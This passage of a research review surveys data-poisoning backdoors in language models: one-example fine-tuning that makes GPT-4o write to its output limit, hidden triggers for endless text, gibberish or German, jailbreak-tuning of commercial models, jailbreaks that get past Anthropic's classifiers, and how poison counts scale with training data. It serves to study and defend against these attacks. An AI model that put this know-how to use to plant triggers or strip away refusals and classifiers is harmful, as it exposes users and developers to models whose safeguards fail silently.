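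Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with the sleeper-agent experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors planted after pretraining survived safety training. That the gibberish trigger survived is therefore weak evidence about whether harmful-answer triggers survive, even in a study that used the same models, share of poisoned data and chat training for both.

### Why answers normally stop

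A model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Suppose, as a simplification, that it does so with the same probability q after every token. The average answer is then 1/q tokens long, so an average of about 500 tokens corresponds to q = 0.002. Such a model would have effectively no chance of reaching 16,384 tokens, the most that GPT-4o could write in one answer in 2024. For 90% of answers to reach that limit, q would have to be about 0.0000064, roughly 300 times smaller. In a real model the probability varies with content and position, but an attacker who wants endless text still has to suppress the end token almost completely.

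Gao and colleagues first tried prompts alone, giving seven untampered models 125 requests for very long outputs, such as counting to a large number or writing a long article. Most models refused or stopped early, and the average answer stayed below 2,000 tokens. They suggest this is because a model rarely writes more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data. Pretraining includes much longer documents, but fine-tuning teaches the model where an answer should end and gives it no practice in writing longer ones.

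They tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4o on nine clean examples and one long, repetitive answer, whose length they varied. The longer that answer was, the more the model wrote when asked to repeat something. Its answers to the other four kinds of request did not get longer, though they should have if the longest fine-tuning answer set one general limit. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a model learns how long to continue for each kind of request.

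### One poisoned example in GPT-4o

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues made the repetitive answer as long as OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on this example and nine clean ones, for less than a dollar. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on ten clean examples. They then sent each model 100 requests to repeat something many times.

| Model | Average answer after clean fine-tuning | Average answer with one poisoned example |
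|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPT-4o mini | 584 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

The average equals the limit, so all 100 answers must have reached it. On two sets of ordinary instructions, the quality and length of the answers hardly changed.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the single poisoned example made up 10% of a training set of only ten. Training went through the data five times, one example at a time, so five of the 50 training steps used the poisoned example. Gao and colleagues did not test whether one such example would have any effect among thousands of clean ones.

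The attack also used no hidden trigger. The behaviour appeared when someone openly asked for repetition, so the attacker would have to send such requests to cause any harm. The test requests were for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions, so a model that followed them exactly would also have written a very long answer. The fine-tuning removed, among other things, the model's tendency to cut extreme requests short. The clearer fault is that the models repeated the right text but continued to the output limit regardless of the number requested.

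A single example was enough only when its answer followed a very regular pattern. Counting worked for the exact request used in training but less reliably for other numbers. With one poisoned example, outputs averaged 1,433 tokens when the example contained a long article and 157 when it contained long source code. Neither kind reached the limit even when five of the ten examples were poisoned. Both target models date from 2024, and the figures may not hold for later ones.

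### Hidden triggers for endless text

In a second group of experiments, Gao and colleagues planted real triggers, but only in open models. They assumed an attacker who controls the fine-tuning program as well as the data, and who would publish the altered model for others to download. The trigger was an ordinary phrase naming a year, and 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained it.

They compared three methods. Two left the training procedure unchanged and removed the end token from the poisoned answers, which were normal in one method and short and repetitive in the other. The third used normal answers without the end token and also changed the loss so that training lowered the probability of the end token at every position. A contributor who supplies only text could not normally use any of these methods, because the fine-tuning program usually adds the end token itself. The table gives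 the average length, in tokens, of answers to prompts with the trigger.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Normal answers, no end token | Repetitive answers, no end token | Changed loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

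With 1% of the data poisoned, removing the end token from normal answers had no effect on the three Llama models. The clean examples still trained them to stop when an answer was complete, and a missing token is only a weak signal to keep going. A repetitive answer is never complete, so it gives the model a pattern it can continue indefinitely. With 5% of the data poisoned, removing the end token from normal answers also worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, raising the average output to 2,122 tokens.

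With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, answers without the trigger stayed roughly their usual length. When the team poisoned 10% of the data and changed the loss function, the backdoor also affected answers without the trigger. Llama-2-7B-Chat's untriggered answers then averaged 392 tokens, compared with 133 at the 1% rate.

The same researchers extended the attack to agents, meaning models that act through other software. With 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger made coding agents based on Llama 2 write an endless program in every test. The model's answer is short, but the program wastes computing time on the machine that runs it. With 0.1% poisoned, the smaller agent's ASR was 97.8% on one standard set of programming problems and 22.6% on another, so the measured success of a backdoor planted with little data can depend heavily on the test questions.

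### Why researchers use gibberish as a test

Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 2025 study with Souly and colleagues, said the study used gibberish because it is a clear goal that is easy to measure, and because researchers can check for success in a model that has only been pretrained.

The second reason matters most when training is expensive. Once a model in pretraining writes fluent text, a researcher can save a copy at any point, have it continue some passages with and without the trigger, and compare the perplexities. Repeating this test on copies saved at different points shows when the backdoor appears and how many poisoned documents the model had seen by then. A harmful-answer trigger is hard to test this way during pretraining because the model has not yet learned to refuse. If it complies with most harmful requests without the trigger, a high attack success rate is not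 evidence that the trigger works. The researcher would first have to give every saved copy its own safety training, and a negative result could then mean either that the backdoor never formed or that the safety training removed it.

Gibberish is also easier to grade than harmful answers, because random characters score so differently from normal prose that the exact threshold rarely matters.

### What gibberish leaves untested

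Souly and colleagues describe the effect of a gibberish trigger as "a collapse in the generative distribution of the model". To produce it, a model only has to recognise the trigger and ignore the rest of the prompt, whereas a harmful-answer backdoor requires it to understand the request, plan an answer and stay coherent. The number of poisoned examples needed for gibberish may therefore be too low for a more skilled behaviour. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bypassing safety training or for planting faults in code. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also testing a trigger that switches the model from English to German, which requires it to write coherent German.

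The evidence on gibberish also comes overwhelmingly from pretraining. A search up to October 2026 found only two experiments that planted a trigger for meaningless output by fine-tuning alone, and neither was mainly about gibberish.

In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Wan and colleagues tried to spoil a model's output on any task by poisoning its training data. Random answers lowered performance by an average of 20.0 points, and answers that repeated the trigger phrase lowered it by 39.3. Models trained on the repeated phrase often did not repeat it. Instead, they produced a single character or ended the answer at once, and their average output was two characters long. This counts as denial of service because the output was worthless, but it was nearly empty, unlike the random text that later studies measured.

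The other gibberish backdoor comes from *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), a study of how to recover hidden triggers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary examples, added the trigger to 1,000 of the prompts (10%) and replaced the answers to those prompts with random gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this data for four passes, then trained it further on reversed copies of the same examples. Finally, they trained the model to guess its own trigger, rewarding guesses that produced the planted behaviour.

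Those rewards roughly show how well the backdoor worked, because the reward for a guess could not exceed the share of test prompts on which it succeeded. Across the five backdoors in the study, the average reward settled between 0.7 and 0.9, so the guessed triggers must have worked at least about 70% of the time. The real trigger for the gibberish backdoor was a character repeated ten times. The guess was only half as long, so the model had learned a looser trigger than the one in the data.

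The two experiments show that fine-tuning alone can plant a trigger for useless output, which is unsurprising because fine-tuning can also plant much harder behaviours. They do not show how many poisoned examples are necessary, because neither team held that number fixed while adding clean data. Souly and colleagues did so in their fine-tuning experiments, but the behaviours they planted were harmful answers and switching to German.

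## Backdoors compared with jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

A harmful-answer backdoor and a jailbreak can produce the same text, but the attacker uses a different method for each. The table compares the two on seven points, and its last column gives the basis for each comparison.

| | Jailbreak | Harmful-answer backdoor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While using the finished model | Before or during training | Definition |
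| Access needed | A way to send prompts | Influence over training data, then a way to send prompts | Definition |
| Who can use it | Anyone who learns the prompt | Anyone who knows the trigger, on the tampered model only | Reasoning |
| Reliability | Varies widely with the prompt and the model | Often high, if the poisoning succeeds | Experiments |
| Quality of answers | Falls, but less in stronger models | Little change on general tests, though few studies check harmful answers for accuracy | Experiments |
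| Accidental discovery | Likely, because many people try | Unlikely if the trigger is an odd phrase | Mostly reasoning |
| Repair | Train the model to refuse, or filter the prompt | Remove the poison and retrain, or train the behaviour away without knowing the trigger | Mostly reasoning |

### Timing, access and users

Anyone who can send a prompt can attempt a jailbreak, but planting a backdoor requires an earlier chance to influence the model's training. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) describes a larger difference, with most jailbreaks needing no access to the model's internals and most backdoor attacks needing access to its parameters. Data poisoning doesn't require parameter access, but the paper questions how practical it is, much as He and colleagues do.

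Backdoors and jailbreaks also require work at different times. A jailbreak takes little effort to try, but the developer may block it, and the attacker then has to find another. A backdoor takes more work beforehand and exists only in the tampered model and its copies. Once it is in place, the attacker only has to add the trigger to each request. Anyone can use a jailbreak that spreads online, while a secret trigger helps only the people who know it.

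Secrecy matters less when the attacker is also the user, such as a customer who fine-tunes a commercial model to answer their own harmful requests. This customer could train the model on harmful examples without a trigger, but experiments at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, suggest that adding one can make the attack stronger.

### Fine-tuning on jailbreaks

Jailbreak-tuning means fine-tuning a model on harmful examples whose prompts contain a jailbreak, then using the same jailbreak on the fine-tuned model. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried it on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran smaller tests on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B).

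The main experiments made three passes over training data that included 100 harmful examples, 2% of the total. In one version, the harmful prompts were plain. In others, the team added text unrelated to safety (such as random words), a harmless style instruction, or a jailbreak. They then sent each model 60 harmful requests with the matching addition and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT.

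GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after plain harmful fine-tuning and 0.7 or more when the data included a style instruction. Jailbreak-tuning scored highest with a family of jailbreaks that the researchers call "competing objectives", which set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. These scores were 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on every model in the main comparison. The researchers also tried several well-known jailbreaks on models they had not fine-tuned, which scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. This comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the researchers made one attempt per request and some of those jailbreaks rely on repeated attempts.

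For GPT-4, the paper gives exact results at a lower poison share of 0.5% (25 of 5,000 examples). The figures below were measured after the fifth pass over the data.

| Addition to the harmful prompts, in training and testing | Refusals | StrongREJECT score | Convincing (1 to 5) | Specific (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.5% | 0.05 | 4.33 | 1.82 |
| A sentence naming the year | 68.6% | 0.25 | 4.24 | 2.88 |
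| A harmless style instruction | 30.8% | 0.49 | 3.79 | 3.73 |
| A cipher jailbreak | 40.4% | 0.24 | 2.29 | 2.21 |
| A competing-objectives jailbreak | 48.1% | 0.39 | 4.02 | 3.60 |

The sentence naming the year is the closest of these to a meaningless trigger. It cut refusals by about 21 percentage points compared with plain harmful fine-tuning on the same number of examples, while the competing-objectives jailbreak cut them by 41. The style instruction did even better, although it is not a jailbreak on its own. Its lead over the competing-objectives jailbreak was 0.10 after each of the last three training passes, so the lead is probably not due to when the researchers stopped training.

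The benefit of a meaningless trigger was less consistent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where the year trigger sometimes did better than plain harmful examples and sometimes worse. The jailbreaks did better than both, except at settings so weak or so strong that every method gave about the same result. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the trigger's benefit depends on how capable the model is, but they did not establish this.

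Jailbreaks that have the model answer in a cipher or in a language with little training text gave weaker results than their refusal rates would suggest. In the GPT-4 table, the cipher produced fewer refusals than the competing-objectives jailbreak but scored much lower because the answers were less convincing and less specific. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an earlier version of the work, that GPT-4o mini could not learn the cipher and repeated short gibberish phrases until it reached its output limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro also seemed unable to learn it. This weakness may shrink as models get better at such encodings and languages.

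The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, adds DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length before answering. A variant of jailbreak-tuning removed the model's safeguards while preserving the quality of its responses.

### The two-by-two test

Jailbreak-tuning changes both the training data and the test prompt, so a high score alone isn't enough to tell which change caused it. To separate the two, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on harmful requests with or without a competing-objectives jailbreak, then tested each version with and without the same jailbreak. The rest of the training data was passages from books. The table gives the results in words because the paper shows them as a chart.

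| | Tested with plain harmful requests | Tested with the jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on plain harmful requests | Some loss of refusals | A larger loss |
| Fine-tuned on requests with the jailbreak | Refusals largely intact | The largest loss |

The original GPT-4 refused nearly everything, and the jailbreak made little difference. It had a larger effect on the model fine-tuned on plain harmful requests, even though that model's training data didn't include the jailbreak. The jailbreak could exploit the model's generally weaker safeguards.

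The lower row is more surprising because the model fine-tuned on jailbreaks was barely more harmful than the original when the researchers left the jailbreak out of the test prompts. In this experiment, then, the jailbreak also worked as a backdoor trigger. With a poison share of 2%, adding the jailbreak to both the training and the test prompts lowered refusals by 60 percentage points more than plain harmful examples and plain requests did after three passes, and by 37 points more after five. With a share of 0.5%, the differences were 43 points after three passes and 41 after five.

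GPT-4 kept most of its refusals even though the training data contained no paired refusals to prevent a leak. This may be because so little of the data was poisoned, or because the jailbreak was several sentences long and easy to tell apart from an ordinary request.

The complete test covers a single jailbreak and a 2023 version of GPT-4. For newer models, the same paper reports results only with the jailbreak in the test prompt. GPT-4o refused 94.6% of such requests before any fine-tuning. After five passes over the data, it refused 75.5% if the data contained only harmless book passages, 14.8% if 25 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, and 10.7% if 100 were. The lowest refusal rate was 3.6%, after three passes with 100 poisoned examples. These results confirm that jailbreak-tuning is reliable on GPT-4o, but not that the model still refused plain requests, which it would have to do for the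 jailbreak to be a hidden trigger.

### Why a trigger might strengthen the attack

Bowen and colleagues hypothesize that a trigger concentrates the attack on a single point in the model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak targets a point that is already weak. A year later, Murphy and colleagues still had no complete explanation.

The formula used earlier for leaks, p = σ(a + b·t), roughly shows how this could work. Plain harmful examples can raise only a, the model's general willingness to comply. If a rises from −4 to −2.14, the model complies with 10.5% of harmful requests, as GPT-4 did in the first row of the results table above. Examples with a trigger also raise b, the trigger's own effect. If b rises by the same amount as a, triggered compliance reaches 43%. The measured rate for the sentence naming the year was lower, at 31%, but still about three times the rate for plain examples.

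A jailbreak starts with a small advantage because its b is above 0 before any training. If its b is 1, the jailbreak raises the original model's compliance from 1.8% to 4.7%, a difference that a tester might dismiss. Fine-tuning that raises compliance to 31% with a meaningless trigger would raise it to 55% with the jailbreak, because the same advantage adds more compliance in the middle of the curve. GPT-4's measured figure was 52%, but the starting values are arbitrary, so the close match is partly luck.

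Two of the results do not fit the formula. The style instruction should have had little or no advantage at the start, but it beat the jailbreak. The formula also predicts that training on jailbreaks would weaken refusals of plain requests as much as training on plain harmful examples does, since *a* rises equally in both cases. After training on jailbreaks, GPT-4 kept more of these refusals than the formula predicts.

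The comparison has other weaknesses. The jailbreak and the style instruction were both longer than the sentence naming the year, and length alone could make a trigger easier to learn. When the researchers added a jailbreak to a training prompt, they also adjusted the answer to match it where necessary, so the datasets differed in more than the meaning of the added text.

### The quality of the answers

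In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. To avoid having to judge harmful text, they trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the correct answers are known, and then jailbroke them. All eight jailbreaks overcame the trained refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

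More recent models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. These averages over many jailbreaks are not directly comparable with the older study's 92%, which was a worst case. Under almost every individual jailbreak, the stronger Anthropic models did as well as or better than the weaker ones.

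Jailbreaks still reduced performance, especially on harder tasks. Across the five models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained without safeguards fell by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, so a less persistent attacker would probably see larger drops.

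Fine-tuning seems to damage a model's abilities less than jailbreaks do, though the evidence is weaker. Murphy and colleagues gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jailbreak-tuning left three of them at about their original level. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, got worse, but it did so after every kind of fine-tuning they compared. These questions were harmless, and StrongREJECT does not check whether a harmful answer is correct. A fairer comparison would put the same difficult questions to one model through a jailbreak and through a planted trigger, but none of these studies does that.

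The quality advantage of backdoors over jailbreaks is therefore probably shrinking. An attacker who can get nearly full performance from a jailbroken model has less reason to tamper with its training data.

### Resistance to jailbreaks in 2026

Developers now use other safeguards alongside refusals. Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues sent jailbroken versions of 25 harmful biology requests to three protected models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and recorded how often the latest classifier let the exchange through.

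Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. A few did so fairly often, but some of those reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, or on at least 23 of the 25 requests, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The paper attributes this ability to well-resourced attackers. By May 2026, then, jailbreaking these models had become difficult for most people. The study covers only Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6, and it is not an independent audit because the developer's own staff ran the test.

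If jailbreaks became much harder, tampering with training data would look more attractive to attackers as another way around a model's refusals. Murphy and colleagues argue that models open to fine-tuning would remain vulnerable even if developers solved jailbreaking completely. But a backdoor's usefulness depends on why jailbreaks fail. If the model has learned to refuse more reliably, a backdoor may still switch off those refusals. If a separate classifier does the blocking, a backdoor in the chat model doesn't affect the classifier, which can still block the harmful exchange.

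People who download an open model can run it without a classifier, but they can also fine-tune their own copy to remove its refusals, so they have little need for a secret trigger. A backdoor is most useful to an attacker when someone else trains and runs the model and the model's own refusals are its main protection.

### Discovery and repair

Many people look for jailbreaks, including ordinary users, paid specialists and government institutes. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, some of which outsiders had reported to Anthropic for a reward. Successful jailbreaks also tend to be easy to detect, because the prompt and the harmful answer appear in the same conversation.

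Testers have much less information to help them find a secret trigger. If the trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. Real searches can be easier, because a model often responds to approximate versions of its trigger and researchers have better methods than guessing. But a tester who asks only plain harmful questions could easily miss the backdoor, as the two-by-two test showed for GPT-4.

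Using a known jailbreak as the trigger makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered. Safety testers routinely try published jailbreaks, so they could set off the planted behaviour even if they don't suspect tampering. They might mistake the backdoor for an ordinary jailbreak, although a jump in compliance compared with the original model would be a warning. An attacker who chooses a random phrase avoids this risk but, judging by the GPT-4 results, may get a weaker effect from the same number of poisoned examples.

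A developer who knows about a jailbreak can train the model to refuse it or train a classifier to recognise it, but neither fix necessarily stops the next jailbreak. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) links this to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The parts of the network that let a jailbreak shift the model from refusing to answering also help it answer harmless questions, so removing the weakness completely could make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

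The developer of a backdoored model could delete the poisoned examples and retrain from a clean copy, but they would need to know that the data is poisoned and which examples to remove. Otherwise they have to suppress a behaviour they may never have seen, which can be difficult even in the laboratory. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress than other kinds. According to the paper, this is likely because they overlap with the model's legitimate safety mechanisms, so removing them also risks affecting normal behaviour.

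### One weakness or two

Backdoors and jailbreaks may both work because a model's refusals are easy to displace. Some of the FAR.AI results support this view. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on plain harmful examples made it more susceptible to a jailbreak that was absent from the training data. Across seven models, jailbreaks that worked better before jailbreak-tuning also tended to work better after it. Murphy and colleagues caution that this correlation is based on few data points, especially for jailbreaks that have much effect without tuning.

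Studies of models' internals suggest the same. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* cites analyses in which successful jailbreaks suppressed signals associated with refusal and made the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. A harmful-answer trigger could well act on the same signals. The backdoors that resisted suppression offer indirect support, since a planted refusal may reuse the model's existing refusal mechanism. But the paper offers this reuse only as a possibility, and planted refusal is the opposite of the compliance that a harmful-answer trigger produces.

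The other view is that backdoors and jailbreaks differ in kind. A jailbreak exploits what the model has already learned, so testers can search for prompts that work. A secret trigger has no such effect until the model is trained on the poisoned examples. The sentence naming the year, for example, contains no argument for answering a harmful request, yet it became an effective trigger after 25 examples. The style instruction is even harder to explain as an existing weakness, because it outperformed a real jailbreak. Backdoors can also make a model write gibberish or switch to German, neither of which depends on weak refusals.

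Most of this evidence is compatible with both views, because they concern different stages of the attack. The first is more persuasive about what fails inside the model when it gives a harmful answer, and the second about how the trigger comes to work and why testers struggle to find it. The views differ on defence. If refusals are the shared weakness, training a model to resist jailbreaks should also raise the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a harmful-answer trigger, while leaving the number needed for a trigger that switches the model's output to German about the same. None of these studies tested that prediction.

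## How many poisoned examples are needed as the training set grows, October 2025

That prediction compares poison counts, which are a useful measure of a model's resistance only if they do not depend heavily on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

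The experiments covered two stages of training. In pretraining, the triggers made models write gibberish or switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, the triggers made models give harmful answers or make the same switch to German. Each poisoned example was a whole document in the gibberish pretraining experiment, but a single question and answer in fine-tuning. The counts from the two stages are therefore not comparable, although the pattern was similar.

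### Gibberish triggers in pretraining

For the largest experiment, the team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal because a 2022 study of a model named Chinchilla recommended it as the best use of a fixed computing budget.

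The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. With four model sizes, this gave 12 combinations. To vary the amount of clean data independently of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, which added another 12. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

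Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and random tokens. To test for the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, above the team's threshold of 50 for a successful attack. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size.

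The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens (20 for each of its 600 million parameters), so the poisoned share was 0.0035%. The table repeats this calculation for the other model sizes. Its last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to keep the share at 0.0035%.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
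|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in their main experiments. The same share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

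The smallest model's results fit even less well with the idea that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the half-sized dataset of 6 billion tokens, where they made up 0.0028% of the text. It worked with 250 in the double-sized dataset of 24 billion tokens, though they made up only 0.00175%.

These outcomes alone do not show that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. The team tried only three counts, so the number needed could have been 110 at one model size and 240 at another without changing which attacks succeeded. Charts published by Anthropic narrow the range by plotting the trigger's effect against the number of poisoned documents each model had been trained on so far. The trigger began to work after about 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter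 model and 150 to 250 in the smallest. These figures help explain why 100 documents failed, since training ended at about the point where the backdoor would have started to appear.

The smallest model may have needed slightly more poison than the others, whereas if clean data diluted the poison, the larger models would have needed more. With 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to respond, about three-quarters of the way through training, and its final increase in perplexity was roughly half that of the larger models. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

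Larger models tend to learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this could offset a weakening effect of the extra clean data. To separate these two effects, model size must stay fixed while the amount of data changes, as it does in the runs with half and twice the usual data. In those runs, the trigger began to work after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. However, the runs cover only a fourfold range of data in models of up to 2 billion parameters, and they stop at 40 tokens per parameter, while developers often train small models on far more than that. Whether larger models are offsetting a weakening effect hardly matters to an attacker as long as developers increase model size and data together.

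### Switching to German in pretraining

The team repeated the test with the trigger that switches a model from English to German. To avoid training from scratch, they used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model whose developers had published copies saved during training. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with poisoned examples mixed in. The paper reports poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5%, although the batch settings it lists imply higher rates.

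All the runs used the same amount of data, so a run with a lower share of poisoned examples took longer to reach a given number of them and had seen more clean text by then. When Souly and colleagues plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned examples seen, runs with different shares followed nearly the same curve. The main exception was that runs with poisoned examples packed densely into each batch needed more of them to reach the same attack success rate.

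A second version of the experiment took copies of Pythia from a quarter of the way through its original training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. The last copy had seen about four times as much clean text as the first. With the same learning rate, four poisoned batches were enough to produce a high attack success rate in all three. Those batches contained 4,096 examples, many more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but each copy was updated only four times.

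The backdoor did little visible damage to Pythia. Clean accuracy did not change, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, and a backdoored model's scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

### Harmful-answer triggers in fine-tuning

Because a finished chat model has already learned to refuse, the team could test a harmful-answer trigger directly in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the three-part mixture described earlier. They kept only harmful questions that the original model refused, and removed training questions too similar to the test questions. They trained for one pass over the data in batches of 32, repeated each setting five times and reported the median.

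The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, dataset size had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR), as long as the poisoned examples were spread randomly through the data. Clean accuracy (CA) and near-trigger accuracy (NTA) stayed high, so the models generally kept refusing when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong.

To look for wider damage, Souly and colleagues tested one poisoned model picked at random, the one mentioned earlier that reached an ASR of 96%. They gave it 100 multiple-choice questions each from ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which cover school science, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

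| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model lost between 7 and 30 percentage points, but the unpoisoned one lost between 18 and 45, so the fine-tuning itself probably did the damage. Part of the loss occurred because the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, which left the models having trouble replying with the letter of an option. The team suggests that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because each test had 100 questions and there was only one model of each kind.

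The comparison shows that the poison did not cause the fall in accuracy on simple science questions from 95% to 75%. A developer who saw that fall would still have a reason to inspect the fine-tuning data, and might find the poison, unless they already expected such a loss. The team thinks that better harmless examples would prevent it.

The researchers repeated the harmful-answer experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the attack required more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish its training method in detail. The service may use a different learning rate or adjust only a small set of added weights, and the two models may differ in size.

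### Switching to German in fine-tuning

The most precise counts come from a simpler test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Souly and colleagues built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 English questions and answers. They added the trigger to a small number of the questions and replaced the answers to those questions with German translations. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the translations so that the style would match its usual output. They then trained the model in one pass over the data, one example at a time.

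At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. Even if dataset size caused the whole difference, the number needed would have less than doubled while the data grew a hundredfold. Some of the difference is probably noise, because the team ran most settings two or three times at the smaller sizes but usually only once at the largest.

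### The kind of clean data that grew

In the Llama experiment, every dataset had as many refusals as poisoned examples. A dataset of n examples, β of them poisoned, therefore contained β harmful questions with the trigger, β harmful questions with refusals, and n − 2β harmless questions. For a fixed β, the larger datasets added only harmless questions, which were unrelated to the attack. With 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals, the smallest dataset had 800 harmless questions and the largest had 99,800.

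Training on refusals counteracts a harmful-answer backdoor more directly than training on harmless questions does, and a developer who enlarges a safety dataset would presumably add more refusals. If refusals made up 10% of a dataset of 100,000, the 100 poisoned examples would be mixed with 10,000 refusals instead of 100. The Llama experiment does not show whether 100 poisoned examples would still be enough.

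The German test gives some reason to think the number of poisoned examples needed would not rise much. Every clean example in it paired an English question with an English answer, so the data that trained against the backdoor grew a hundredfold, yet the number needed hardly changed. But the harmful-answer case may be different, because training on harmful answers tends to weaken refusals in general, and additional refusals could do a good deal to restore them. A few dozen German answers may not have made GPT-3.5 Turbo any less likely to answer ordinary questions in English, in which case little needed correcting.

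If the victim's dataset contains no refusals, the attacker may also have to supply the matched refusals to keep the backdoor hidden. The attacker would then contribute 200 examples, only 100 of which contain the trigger.

### A curve for the Llama results

Souly and colleagues summarised their measurements with formulas. They found these by symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple operations, such as multiplication and exponentiation, and looks for a simple formula that fits the data. For the Llama experiment, it produced

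ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the poison count. The exponent is the negative of 0.86^β. Each additional poisoned example multiplies 0.86^β by 0.86, so the exponent approaches 0 as β grows. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so the ASR approaches 0.86 whatever the size of the dataset.

To find the poison count that gives an ASR of 80%, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for β:

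0.86^β · ln n = ln(0.86 / 0.8) = 0.0723

β = ln(ln n / 0.0723) / ln(1 / 0.86)

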